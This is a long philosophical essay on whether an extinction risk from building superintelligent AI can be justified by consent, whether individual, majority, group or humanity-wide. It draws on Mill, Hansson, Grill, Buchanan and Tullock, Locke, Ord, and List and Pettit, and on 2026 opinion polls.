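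Unanimous consent to a project depends on the most cautious person affected. The risk must be within everyone's limit, so one person who would accept no added risk is enough to prevent unanimity. When friends plan a dangerous climb, such a person can stay home while the others go, but nobody can opt out of a risk of human extinction.

### Hansson's veto problem

If consent is missing whenever one person refuses, a single refusal might seem enough to stop the project. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson raised this problem in 2006 against writers who wanted to extend informed consent from medicine to engineering, land use and business. If every affected person may refuse, hardly any large project can go ahead, because somebody living near a planned dam or airport will object. If they may not refuse, the arrangement is not informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right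 to opt out", as Häggström quotes him. Häggström added that giving everyone a veto would have halted the technological progress that has created so much wealth.

Hansson also pointed out that planners often cannot say exactly whom a project will affect. This difficulty does not arise with extinction, which would affect everyone alive. Another of his objections was that informed consent lets people accept or reject a finished proposal but gives them no part in designing it. This objection applies strongly to AI. Suppose a company held a referendum on its plan to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A voter who would prefer to seek the same medical cures with weaker, specialised systems could only vote no, and would seem to be voting against the cures.

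The veto problem is serious for anyone who thinks a project needs the consent of everyone it affects. Mill did not think so, and he left society free to permit other-regarding risks, just as it permits airports even though some neighbours object to the noise and the small chance of a crash.

Requiring unanimous consent for a risk to count as self-regarding therefore doesn't give each of 8 billion people a veto. In the example above, the 6,000 people who refused could not stop the project by themselves. Their refusal would only prevent its supporters from claiming that the risk concerned nobody else, so the supporters would have to defend the project on its merits.

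### Two replies to Hansson

The Finnish philosopher Jukka Varelius replied in 2008 that informed consent could still be useful in collective decisions. He thought an individual veto was sometimes appropriate. Where it was not, he proposed that each person's power over the decision should depend on how much they have at stake. For example, if someone owns land that means nothing to him, and other people can survive only by using it, Varelius thought it would be strange to let the owner forbid them.

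His proposal makes good sense for a new road, where a family that would lose its house would have more say than a driver who would save two minutes. It is less helpful with extinction, because everyone's life is at stake. If that entitles a person to a veto, everybody has one and Hansson's problem returns. If it entitles a person only to a large share of the decision, everybody's share is about the same, and the procedure is close to an ordinary vote.

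Some people also have their lives at stake on the other side, such as a cancer patient who hopes AI will find a cure in time. Varelius's method would at least give weight to that patient's claim, which a universal veto would not. But someone whose interests are outweighed has not consented to the result, however fair the weighing was.

Wong questioned whether consent had to mean what Hansson took it to mean. He thought that writers on geoengineering had committed themselves too quickly to explicit consent, in which people actually say yes. Consent can also be implied, when an observer infers it from how people behave in similar situations, or hypothetical, when people would agree under suitable conditions. Wong argued that the choice between these depends on one's ideal of democracy. People who want citizens to take part directly in decisions will demand explicit consent, while those satisfied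 with representative government may accept a decision by legitimate institutions even if nobody asked them.

Wong acknowledged that the alternatives have problems. Implied consent works only if someone can compare the new risk with one that people already tolerate, and whoever makes the comparison ends up deciding for everyone else. Hypothetical consent depends on which conditions one imagines, and people with different ideas of a good life may not agree on those conditions. For example, some people would welcome an AI future of thousand-year lives without work, while others would find it dismal even if it carried no danger.

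Wong was mainly concerned with legitimacy, meaning what gives an institution or its decisions authority over people. He distinguished this from the question of how to justify imposing a risk on a particular individual. Mill's consent clause bears on the second question. A parliament might have full authority to approve an AI project, and citizens might have a duty to respect its decision. But the project would still endanger people who had not agreed to it, so the risk would be other-regarding even if a legitimate body had permitted it.

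### Does using AI amount to consent?

Some defenders of the AI industry believe the public has already consented to the risk by using the industry's products. People sign up for chatbots, pay for them and recommend them to friends, and most do so voluntarily. A version of this argument from implied consent is reasonable for ordinary products. Someone who buys a motorcycle has accepted the usual risks of riding one.

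First, many people do not use AI, and extinction would kill them too. A customer's contract with a company can settle what happens to her data or money, but it cannot permit the company to endanger her neighbour.

Even for customers, choosing to use an existing AI system doesn't mean agreeing to let the company build a much more powerful one. Some customers are also under pressure to use AI, because their employer expects it or because they would otherwise fall behind colleagues who use it.

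Suppose, however, that a customer understands everything and is under no pressure. She believes that AI development has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and she uses a chatbot every day. If she gave it up, she would lose a useful tool, and the danger would remain at almost exactly 10%. Her behaviour shows that she would rather face the danger with the tool than without it, but not that she prefers this to a world without the danger, because she never had that option. The motorcyclist, by contrast, could have avoided the risk by not buying the motorcycle.

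Surveys also suggest that people can use AI heavily without approving of it. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Pew Research poll in which American adults had an overwhelmingly negative view of AI although they were using it more than ever. According to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), Gallup found something similar when it compared countries. People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West".

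A subscription may still add a little to the risk, but people can contribute to a danger without consenting to it. A taxpayer, for example, may help fund a war she opposes.

### What opinion polls can show

Pollsters have at least asked people what they think. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of sampling error of 2.9 percentage points. Labow reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Another 27% chose "about right", according to Ortutay and Sanders. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought the pace was too fast.

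Pollsters at Quinnipiac University asked American adults more directly how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The pollsters also offered four statements about what American AI companies should do. Of those who answered, 47% favoured slowing down, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In a separate question, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

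Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that more people were negative about AI than positive in all of them. The size of the negative group depended partly on the question, because many people choose a middle answer if the pollster offers one. In the Pew survey, 37% did so, while 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned.

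These questions do not measure how much risk people would accept. A patient may be very concerned about an operation and still choose to have it. Conversely, some of the 25% in the Quinnipiac poll who were not so concerned, or not concerned at all, probably think AI could never kill everyone. They have not accepted a 1% risk of extinction. They do not believe the risk exists, and they might refuse it if they did.

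A better survey would state a probability of extinction and a benefit, ask whether the respondent would accept the exchange, and then vary the numbers. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström imagined asking an average person what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 would be worth the prospect of living to the age of 1,000. He expected the person to ask what he had been smoking rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Häggström offered no data for this, and people who are old or seriously ill might answer differently, but he was probably right that most people have never thought about the question. An answer they made up on the spot would be weak evidence of how much risk they would accept after thinking it over.

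Even a perfect survey would measure opinions, not consent. When a patient signs a consent form, she gives the surgeon permission to do something that would otherwise be an assault. A person who tells a pollster that AI development is going at about the right speed does not think she has given anyone permission to risk her life. She has heard no specific proposal, and no developer is waiting for her answer. Pollsters also speak to only a few thousand people, and estimating how many others would give the same answers does not obtain those people's consent.

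Opinions also change. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. A developer who had relied on the unconcerned majority of 2023 would have lost much of it within three years.

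A poll of a modest sample can show that some people do not consent, but showing that everyone consents would require hearing from everyone. If 30% of American adults want companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone has evaluated their safety, that is about 80 million people. Few of them can have consented to the risk of going ahead without such an evaluation. Survey errors of a few percentage points would not change this conclusion.

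### Democratic consent and public buy-in

Several people who accept that unanimous consent is out of reach have asked for a weaker form of public agreement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably.

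The two conditions support each other. If scientists agreed that the work was safe, the public would have a much smaller risk to accept and better information about it. However, the signatories did not define "strong" or specify which public had to agree. A government might argue that a comfortable majority of its own citizens was enough, even though the project would endanger every other country too.

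Häggström thought in 2025 that informed consent in the medical sense did not suit engineering projects that affect whole societies. But it still seemed unjust to him for AI companies to go ahead without asking people, because he expected their plans, even if they succeeded, to upset every part of the labour market and transform society. He wanted AI risk to be a central election issue and voters to be well informed about it, but he saw neither. By October 2026, AI had entered American election campaigns, but largely through disputes over data centres, as Ortutay and Sanders describe. Americans also make up only about 4% of the people at risk.

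In his 2026 essay, Häggström was more definite. He wrote that requiring everyone's consent would be a blanket prohibition, which even he thought might be "a bit much", so he asked instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This condition is far stricter than any that AI companies now observe, and it avoids the veto problem. But it would not satisfy Mill's definition. If 60% of the 6 billion people old enough to be asked said yes, 2.4 billion would not have agreed, and the project would put their lives at risk too.

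## Third test: can the consent of some count as the consent of all?

People often speak of a group's consent when only some of its members have agreed. They say, for example, that a town "agreed" to put fluoride in its drinking water even though several hundred residents objected. If we could take such talk literally, the 60% who accepted an AI project in a world referendum might have consented for the other 40% too, in which case the project would affect nobody without consent.

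Group consent means treating a group as having consented although some of its members have not. In *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* (2009), the philosopher Kalle Grill tried to work out when this is reasonable. He was writing about public health, where a measure often covers everyone or no one. Some people want such measures to help them control themselves, as Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast. Grill thought liberals should value people's freedom to bind themselves as a group, but should also worry about anyone who is bound without having asked to be.

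He treated group consent as a metaphor, because only individuals really consent. He assumed for the sake of argument that a divided group can sometimes be in the same moral position as one whose members all agreed, though he noted that strict libertarians reject this. He also distinguished group consent from voting. A vote by the patients on a ward cannot authorize an operation on one who has refused, so group consent must be more than a majority decision if it is to replace individual consent.

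### Counting the people who agree

Grill began with the simplest rule, that a group consents if a large enough fraction of its members do. He then imagined a group in which some people often choose an unhealthy option and others rarely do. The people who rarely choose it support a ban because they think it would be good for the others, who oppose it. Under the simple rule, the group consents if there are enough of these supporters. But the supporters would give up almost nothing, and Grill thought it made no difference whether there were a thousand of them or a million.

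The obvious repair, counting only self-interested supporters as a fraction of the whole group, lets extra supporters end the group's consent. Grill tested it on a local gambling ban that affects 24 people. Twenty are addicts who want the ban for their own sake, two hardly ever gamble and support it for the addicts' sake, and two love gambling and oppose it. Self-interested supporters make up 83% of the group, so the group consents if the threshold is 70%. If five more people join who hardly gamble and support the ban out of kindness, the figure drops to 69% and the group no longer consents. If four keen gamblers who oppose the ban join instead, the figure is 71% and the group still consents.

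Grill's next rule avoids this by comparing self-interested supporters only with people who refuse. The kindly newcomers then don't change the supporters' share, while the four gamblers reduce it from 91% to 77%. But people can also refuse for the sake of others, perhaps because they think their neighbours are giving up their freedom too lightly. If we leave these people out as well, a million altruists might support a policy while three self-interested people decide whether the group consents. Grill suggested that altruists might count for less, but did not settle how much less or whether altruistic support should count for or against group consent.

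### Weighing gains and losses

All these rules ignore how much the policy matters to each person. Grill used the example of two groups of warriors, each divided 81% to 19%, to show why this is a problem.

In Sparta, the warriors spend their afternoons lying in a shady courtyard, and a proposed decree would forbid this so that they train more. Of the warriors, 81% would rather walk in the fields anyway, and they like the spirit of the decree. The other 19% find the training almost unbearable and get through it only because they can share their troubles in the courtyard.

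In Athens, the proposal is to build a courtyard. The 81% are close to despair because they miss the cultured conversation of civilian life, and a place to talk would matter a great deal to them. The 19% are immigrants from Sparta who would not use it. They do not mind that it would lengthen their walk to the fields, but they dislike the idea of a courtyard.

If 80% support is enough, both groups consent. Grill thought a captain could fairly report that the Athenians welcomed their courtyard, but not that the Spartans welcomed their decree. If support in Athens fell to 79%, a rule based on numbers alone would imply that the Spartans consented and the Athenians did not.

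He considered two remedies. One drops the fractions and asks whether the benefits to self-interested supporters exceed the costs to self-interested refusers. The other keeps the fractions but weights each person by how much they stand to gain or lose. He did not choose between them, and he wrote in his conclusion that it might be more sensible to give up on group consent and justify public health policies in some other way.

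### From restricting options to risking lives

Grill's rules are about policies that take away options, such as gambling or lying in a courtyard. Applying them to an act that might kill people means adapting them, although he made this easier by treating any imposed burden as a restriction. The main difference is that Grill's dissenters survive, so a gambler who loses his poker night can campaign to get it back.

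Suppose that 81% of the 6 billion people old enough to be asked accept a 1% risk of extinction in return for a large gain, and 19% refuse. The refusers number 1.14 billion, and the expected number of deaths among them is 11.4 million. Out of every 100 adults, let 61 accept for their own sake and 20 because they think everybody would be better off. Let 10 refuse for their own sake and 9 for the sake of others, such as their children. If group consent requires 80%, the rules give these results:

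| Who counts | For | Against | Share in favour | Does the group consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, whatever their motive | 81 | 19 | 81% | Yes |
| Self-interested supporters against everybody else | 61 | 39 | 61% | No |
| Self-interested supporters against all refusers | 61 | 19 | 76% | No |
| Self-interested supporters against self-interested refusers | 61 | 10 | 86% | Yes |

The answer changes twice, although nobody changes their mind. In the last row, the group consents only because the rule doesn't count parents who refuse for their children's sake. The table doesn't include the children themselves.

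The rules that weigh gains against losses are simpler to apply if we assume that all 100 adults are thinking of themselves and have 40 years left to live. With a 1% risk of extinction, each loses an average of 0.4 years of life, or about five months, so the 19 refusers lose 7.6 years in total. If each of the 81 supporters expects to gain five years from better medicine, they gain 405 years in total, more than 50 times the refusers' loss. Under these rules the group therefore consents, and it would even if each supporter gained only five weeks.

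This calculation leaves out the danger to the supporters. Grill asked whether to count people's gains and losses gross, as here, or net, and he leaned towards net. If we subtract each supporter's own loss of 0.4 years, they would need to gain about six months each. If the new medicine would also reach the refusers, we should subtract their gains from their losses too, and an average gain of about five months for everyone would be enough. But that figure would be the same if 19% had accepted and 81% had refused. Grill saw that once his rule counts everybody's net gains, it becomes ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and who consented no longer matters.

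There is about one child under 15 for every three adults. If each child has 65 years left, a 1% risk of extinction means an expected loss of about 22 years of children's lives for every 100 adults, almost three times the refusers' loss.

So far we have measured the refusers' loss as an average. If we instead count what they could lose, the total is 760 years, or 40 for each of the 19. That is more than the supporters' 405, so the group does not consent. Whether the 81% can consent for the rest therefore depends on how we measure the refusers' loss.

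Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gave a reason to distrust the average. If compulsory seat belts reduce a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year, because chance evens out over many separate accidents. It cannot even out over a single nuclear war or ecological disaster that threatens human life. The refusers would either all keep their 40 years or all lose them, and none would lose the average five months.

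However, if we looked only at the possible loss, a risk of one in a trillion would count as heavily as a risk of 10%. A reasonable person would give some weight to the probability but might still count a small chance of extinction as much worse than its average loss. In this example, the refusers would have to count it as about 53 times worse before their losses outweighed the supporters' gains. Someone who cares mostly about living longer probably would not weigh it that heavily. Concern for her children, or for everything humanity might still do, could easily lead a person to do so, but Grill's self-interested rules exclude concern for others.

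In each of Grill's two cases, one side has almost nothing at stake, so it is easy to see which side should prevail. With extinction risk, however, the supporters may want the gain as badly as the Athenians wanted their courtyard, and the refusers could lose far more than the Spartans.

### How large a majority?

The 80% in these examples was only an assumption. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed choosing such a figure by asking which voting rule a self-interested person would want in a constitution before knowing which side of later votes he would be on.

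The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* describes two kinds of cost. One is the harm a person expects from decisions that go against him. If any resident could order street repairs at public expense, everybody would order their own, and the town would pay for too many repairs. This expected harm shrinks as more people have to agree, and it disappears under unanimity, because each person can then block whatever would hurt him.

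The other cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which grows with the number of people who must agree and rises steeply near unanimity. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, illustrates this with a zoning rule under which 20% of nearby property owners can block a change in land use. Under this rule, an owner who holds out for more money takes a risk, because too few neighbours may join him to block the change. If the change needed everyone's consent, each owner could demand the whole profit from it.

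The best majority is the one that minimizes the sum of the two costs. Buchanan and Tullock found nothing special about 51% and expected the best majority to vary with the kind of decision.

They drew curves without numbers, but a simple formula that gives curves of the same general shape shows how the best majority changes as the stakes rise. Let *q* be the share of people who must agree. Suppose a person expects to lose *L*(1 − *q*) from being outvoted and *cq*/(1 − *q*) from the effort of reaching agreement, where *L* measures how much harm a decision could do her and *c* how hard it is to agree. Her total expected loss is smallest when *q* = 1 − √(*c*/*L*). The best majority is therefore 50% if *L* is four times *c*, 90% if it is a hundred times *c*, and 99.9% if it is a million times *c*.

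If *c* is an hour of her time and *L* is the five months of life she would lose on average from a 1% extinction risk, the best majority is about 98%. A majority of that size could still outvote 120 million adults. If she sets *L* at the full 40 years, the best majority is about 99.8%. Other formulas would give different figures, but those would also move towards unanimity as the possible harm grew.

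Buchanan and Tullock thought a person would accept only a rule close to unanimity for decisions that could severely damage him, such as confiscating his property. If that rule made agreement impossible, he might prefer to have no collective decision and live with whatever private individuals did.

This last step does not carry over to AI, where private companies may create the danger. If there is no collective decision, a company could launch its system without anyone's agreement. A cautious person would therefore require a very large majority to permit the risk but a much smaller one to stop it, since extinction is permanent and a later vote can lift a ban. A ban would still do some irreversible harm, because some people would die waiting for treatments that the project might have produced.

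Buchanan and Tullock's reason for accepting anything less than unanimity is also weaker here. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, they explained that a person agrees to a rule under which he will sometimes be outvoted because he expects a long series of decisions. He may lose the vote on a road this year and win the one on a school next year. A vote that leads to extinction would be the last in the series, so the losers could not win a later one. People who dislike a town's decisions can also move to another town, which limits how much harm the majority can do them, but nobody can move away from a risk of human extinction.

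The argument also assumes that people choose the rule before they know how later votes will affect them. The founders and investors of an AI company already know roughly what they would gain, so they have a reason to argue for whatever size of majority they think they can win.

Buchanan and Tullock suggested paying the people who would otherwise refuse, which could produce real consent. With 81% in favour, 1,000 dollars from each supporter would provide about 4,260 dollars for each refuser. People accept dangerous jobs for higher pay, and anyone who freely took the money, knowing the danger, would have consented in Mill's sense. But some people would refuse at any price, and others would pretend to in order to be paid more. Children could not validly accept the money.

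### What a majority can authorise

The best argument for letting a majority decide is that refusing a project also imposes losses. If 19% of adults could stop the project in the example, the other 81% would lose five years of life each, or about 24 billion years in total. One side has to live with the other's choice, and it seems unfair that the smaller side should always win. If every dissenter had a veto over every risk, the result would be what Hansson called "a society of stalemates".

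This is a good argument for allowing some risks that not everyone accepts, but a majority's permission is not the consent of the people who refused. A reluctant conscript may have a duty to serve, but he has not consented to being shot at just because his neighbours voted for the war.

In chapter IV of *On Liberty*, Mill trusted majorities more on other-regarding questions than on self-regarding ones. He thought that public opinion about people's duties to each other, "though often wrong, is likely to be still oftener right", because people are judging how some conduct would affect their own interests. He thought a majority was as likely to be wrong as right when it made rules about conduct that affects only the person who engages in it. Someone who relies on a vote to justify an extinction risk is therefore treating the risk as other-regarding, since people would not need anybody's vote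 to take a self-regarding one.

The risk is still other-regarding after the vote, so those who refused consent can still demand a justification, including an account of whether they will get a fair share of the benefits. A later majority can also withdraw the permission without invading anyone's private liberty.

Hansson thought that people have a right not to be exposed to risks by others, but that this right is overridden if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but each benefits from being able to drive. Hansson did not propose to let the majority decide, and by his standard a majority of 81% would not be enough if the gains went mainly to the people who voted yes.

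Strict libertarians would go further and reject majority permission. Grill mentioned a version, associated with the philosopher Robert Nozick, that allows restricting people against their will only when there is no other way to avoid a catastrophe. That exception would support stopping a project that might kill everyone, but it would support going ahead only if the project were the only way to avoid a catastrophe.

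According to an older argument, outvoted people did consent, only earlier. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke held that when people unite into a political community, each of them agrees to be bound by its majority. He thought this was necessary because unanimous consent on each question is "next to impossible ever to be had", and a community that always needed it would fall apart at once. On this view, a person who votes against a law has still consented to the procedure that produced it.

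Even in Locke's account, the majority's power has limits. Members give up only the power needed for the purposes that brought them together, which include living safely, and they may agree in advance to require more than a bare majority. A gamble with every member's life is hard to reconcile with those purposes. Locke's argument also depends on everyone having joined the community. The 8 billion people an extinction risk would endanger belong to many states, and they have never agreed to let a majority of humanity decide for them.

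## Fourth test: can humanity consent as a single body?

A climber can choose to risk her life without the consent of her cells, although they would die with her. If humanity were a single agent in the same way, extinction would be a risk to its own life, and a person who refused the risk would be part of the risk-taker instead of a bystander. Bostrom's comparison of humanity to a patient considering dangerous surgery fits this view, because a patient is one person who can consent.

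A group agent is a group organised so that it can form its own judgments and aims and act on them. A company, the usual example, can agree to a merger that half its staff oppose, and the merger is still the company's decision. Humanity would have to resemble a company quite closely to agree to anything in this way. Even then, it is doubtful that a group's agreement could cover the lives of its members.

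### Humanity as a young person

Toby Ord has done the most to popularise the idea of humanity as an agent. His book *The Precipice* (2020) describes humanity as prudent or imprudent, patient or impatient, as one might describe a person. *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* (Sandberg, 2025) quotes a passage in which Ord looks at humanity "as a group agent, comprising all of us over all time".

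*Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity* (Ord, 2020) compares our species to an adolescent. A typical species survives for about a million years and humanity is about 200,000 years old, which would make it 16 on the scale of an 80-year life. Like a teenager, it is quickly becoming stronger and is careless about danger. In *The Precipice*, however, Ord places humanity in its "earliest infancy", because the Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years. Assuming 500 million years, humanity is about 12 days old on the same scale. Either comparison supports Ord's point that a short period of recklessness could deprive humanity of a very long future.

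Neither picture supports the claim that humanity can consent to a gamble, since children cannot give valid consent. Ord noted that societies steer the young away from dangers they do not yet understand. He concluded that humanity, which has no guardian to do this, must grow up fast.

Ord also counts the dead and the unborn as part of humanity. About 100 billion people lived before us, so the 8 billion now alive are about 7% of everyone so far, and a much smaller share if many people are still to come. If the dead, the living and the unborn together make up the agent, the living cannot consent for it by agreeing among themselves.

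Ord wrote that one could treat a civilisation's virtues and vices as morally fundamental or simply as a useful way to diagnose its weaknesses. He granted that "humanity is not a coherent agent", but replied that the same is true of all collective agents, and that people still talk about a company's interests. This is a good reply to the objection that human beings disagree, since a company's directors disagree too. But the directors can settle what the company will do by voting, and humanity has no equivalent body. Talking about humanity's virtues and vices may still help to diagnose its weaknesses, but it doesn't show that humanity can consent to a risk.

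Sandberg defended a more literal view. He defined a civilisation as a cohesive, long-lasting social structure with a high degree of coordination, and argued that it can have a character and act on reasons. One objection is that general laws fix the course of history whatever individuals intend, just as the pressure of a gas does not depend on the path of any one molecule. Sandberg answered that small groups have sometimes changed the course of the world, as the delegates at Bretton Woods did when they designed the postwar monetary system in 1944. This is a fair answer to fatalism, but it does not show that humanity chose the change the delegates made.

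Sandberg himself questioned whether humanity is currently capable of autonomy, because its institutions have too little control over what states do. He saw signs that humanity might become an autonomous agent later, including the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

### Duties without an agent

People often say that humanity must end poverty or stop climate change. In *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, Wringe (2018) defended the idea that such duties can fall on humanity as a whole, though he assumed for the sake of argument that humanity is not an agent.

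He imagined a boat that is sinking close to land. It will stay afloat if the passengers who can swim jump out, but no swimmer can save it alone, and there is no time to set up a way of deciding together. If the swimmers all stay aboard and the others drown, they cannot excuse themselves by saying that they were never an organised group. Their ability to save the boat together was enough to give them a duty to do so. But being able to do something together does not make people a single agent. Theresa May and Jeremy Corbyn, who led rival parties, could together make the 2017 British general election close, but they were not a team.

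Wringe's earlier paper, *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, explains who has to act on a duty of this kind. In 1945 the German people may have had a duty to bring Nazi officials to justice, but no German could hold a trial alone. Each had a duty to help build a state with courts that could. Similarly, if humanity has a duty to avoid extinction, people alive today may have to build institutions that can control dangerous technology. *What Can We Do?* (Wringe 2025) adds that people can appropriately regret a harm that no existing agent could have prevented, if they could have formed an agent that would have prevented it.

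A group needs more organisation to consent than to do its duty. The swimmers can do their duty by each jumping overboard, without anyone speaking for them. But suppose the captain of a passing ship offers to tow the boat through dangerous rocks and asks whether the passengers agree. Some shout yes and others shout no. The passengers as a group have not answered, and cannot until they have some way of turning the shouts into a single reply.

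Wringe's "global collective" also includes only the world's rational agents. Even if it could consent, the risk would still fall on babies and young children, who are outside it.

### What a group agent needs

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out the conditions for group agency in a 2011 book. As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises them, an agent must have beliefs or other representations of the world, desires or preferences, and the ability to process both and act on them. List and Pettit thought that companies, trade unions, governments and universities can meet these conditions.

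Human beings share many beliefs, but a group doesn't hold a belief just because most of its members do. Pettit (2023) argued in *Five elements of group agency* that a group agent needs a voice that its members have authorised, and that what this voice declares settles what the group thinks. If a company's board declares a product safe, that is the company's judgment even if half its engineers disagree. Nobody is authorised to declare humanity's judgment about the danger of AI.

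Almost everyone wants to stay alive, but people can share an aim without having a way to make decisions as a group. Pettit gave the example of strangers on a beach who form a chain into the water to rescue a drowning child. They act together on a shared aim, but they have no procedure for deciding what to do if there were a raft on the beach, or if the child were stuck on a cliff. A lifeguard service would have one. The countries in the Montreal Protocol are more like the lifeguards, because they meet regularly and have tightened the treaty's limits several times. No comparable body decides how much risk from AI the world should accept.

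Humanity falls furthest short in its ability to act on a decision. A climber who decides to turn back can do so, but if a world referendum rejected an AI project, a developer with its government's support might go ahead anyway. A yes vote would have the same problem. If people accepted a 1% risk on condition that independent inspectors could stop the work, humanity would need some way to hold the developer to that condition.

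### The voting paradox

A world assembly might try to speak for humanity by majority vote. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that a group could speak in this way, but Pettit argued that majority voting can commit a group to views that no rational agent could act on. Suppose three voters agree that an AI system should be launched if and only if the risk is low enough and the benefit is large enough.

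| | The risk is low enough | The benefit is large enough | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voter B | Yes | No | No |
| Voter C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for launching and rejects the launch. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009) describes a court with the same problem. Two of its three judges find that a contract forbade an action, and two find that the defendant did it, but two also find the defendant not liable.

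The assembly would launch if it voted on the two reasons and drew the conclusion from the results, but not if it voted directly on the launch. Whoever chooses the procedure therefore chooses the outcome. If 6 billion voters divided equally among these three positions, a vote on the reasons would approve a launch that 4 billion of them opposed.

Suppose the voters add a third condition, that the benefits be fairly shared, and each voter thinks a different condition has not been met. Every condition then passes by two votes to one, although all three voters oppose the launch.

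Other voting rules do not remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can meet four demands at once when a group has to judge two separate claims and a third that combines them:

- It works for any consistent set of opinions that the members may hold.
- It always gives the group a consistent and complete set of judgments.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It settles each question only by the members' opinions on that question, and in the same way for every question.

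A higher threshold avoids the contradiction but may leave the group without a verdict. Every consistent voter disagrees with at least one of the three majority verdicts in the table, so the shares who disagree with each must add up to at least 100%. If all three verdicts had more than two thirds of the votes, those shares would add up to less than 100%, so requiring more than two thirds prevents all three from passing. But in the example no verdict has that much support, so the assembly would decide nothing. With nine conditions for launching instead of two, each verdict would need more than 90% of the votes.

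Pettit preferred a straw vote, in which the members vote on each question in turn and check whether the result fits their earlier votes. If it does not, they discuss which result to give up. To become consistent in the example, the group would have to adopt one of three views that most of its members reject: that the risk is too high, that the benefit is too small, or that the launch should go ahead. If nobody gives way, Pettit thought, the group has failed and may have to dissolve.

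A referendum on the launch alone would avoid the paradox, because the answer to one yes-or-no question cannot contradict itself. But it would be hard to know what a yes vote covered. Suppose 60% vote yes, and the developer then discovers that the risk is twice as high as it had said. A surgeon in that position could ask the patient whether she still agrees, but the developer would have to guess why people had voted yes or wait for another referendum.

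### Who could answer for humanity?

Pettit counts states as group agents, and governments regularly make promises on behalf of their citizens. If every state ratified a treaty that accepted a 1% risk of extinction, the treaty would be the closest thing to consent by humanity as a whole. But many governments do not let their citizens vote them out, and the others won their last elections mostly on other issues. Locke's limits on a majority's power over its members would apply to these governments too.

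The United Nations is the obvious body to speak for all states. In its General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and most resolutions are not binding. The Security Council can bind states, but it has only 15 members, and any of the five permanent ones can block a decision. The Council's main responsibility is to maintain international peace and security, which might give it grounds to stop a project that endangered everyone, but probably not to accept the danger on everyone's behalf.

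Wringe mentioned a world state or a worldwide federation as ways humanity might acquire a decision structure. A more modest proposal would be a global assembly of 1,000 people drawn by lot. About 180 would be Indian and about 40 American, and all the members would have time to study the danger. Their verdict would be much better evidence than an ordinary poll of what people would accept after thinking it over. But people who weren't drawn would still have the right to refuse the risk.

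Without any such body, a few people have tended to speak for humanity on their own authority. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) criticised the field of existential risk studies for this. It argued that the field's most influential approach rests on three unusual beliefs: that becoming posthuman is valuable, that we should maximise total well-being, and that effects on the distant future matter most. Most of the researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors provide much of the money. Ord wrote that if we steer humanity to safety, "we will have time to think", and Cremer and Kemp asked who "we" are. People would disagree about whether slower or faster technological progress is a risk to humanity.

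Some of their evidence is thin. To show that transhumanists come from a narrow group, they cite a survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of them men, but the survey dates from 2007 and did not cover extinction researchers. They also accept that an unrepresentative view may be correct, and that most people would probably agree that extinction is bad. Their criticism therefore has less force against a researcher who warns of extinction than against one who decides that some chance of it is worth taking, because only the second needs authority from the people put at risk.

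The same criticism applies to the leaders of AI companies. Cremer and Kemp borrow a definition of an elite as a group that has decision-making power and is unlikely to result from choosing people at random from the population. The board of any AI company fits that definition.

### Communities that can say yes or no

Some groups accept or refuse, as one body, proposals that their members cannot escape individually. Under the United Nations declaration on their rights, Indigenous peoples can give or withhold "free, prior and informed consent" to certain measures that affect them, especially on their lands. *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, explains that a people holds this power collectively and that individual members cannot exercise it.

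An Indigenous people can answer as a body because it existed before anyone asked the question, with members and usually its own laws and institutions. According to the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, it should choose its own representatives without interference, and it may refuse a proposal or suggest a different one. Governments should begin talks before they have settled the important details, and should explain whether a project could be reversed. States do not always do this. The United Nations' *Report on the study on implementing free, prior and informed consent* (2023) notes that people still debate whether such consent is a right, a principle or a safeguard. The distinction matters because if a government only has to consider a refusal, the refusal may not stop the project.

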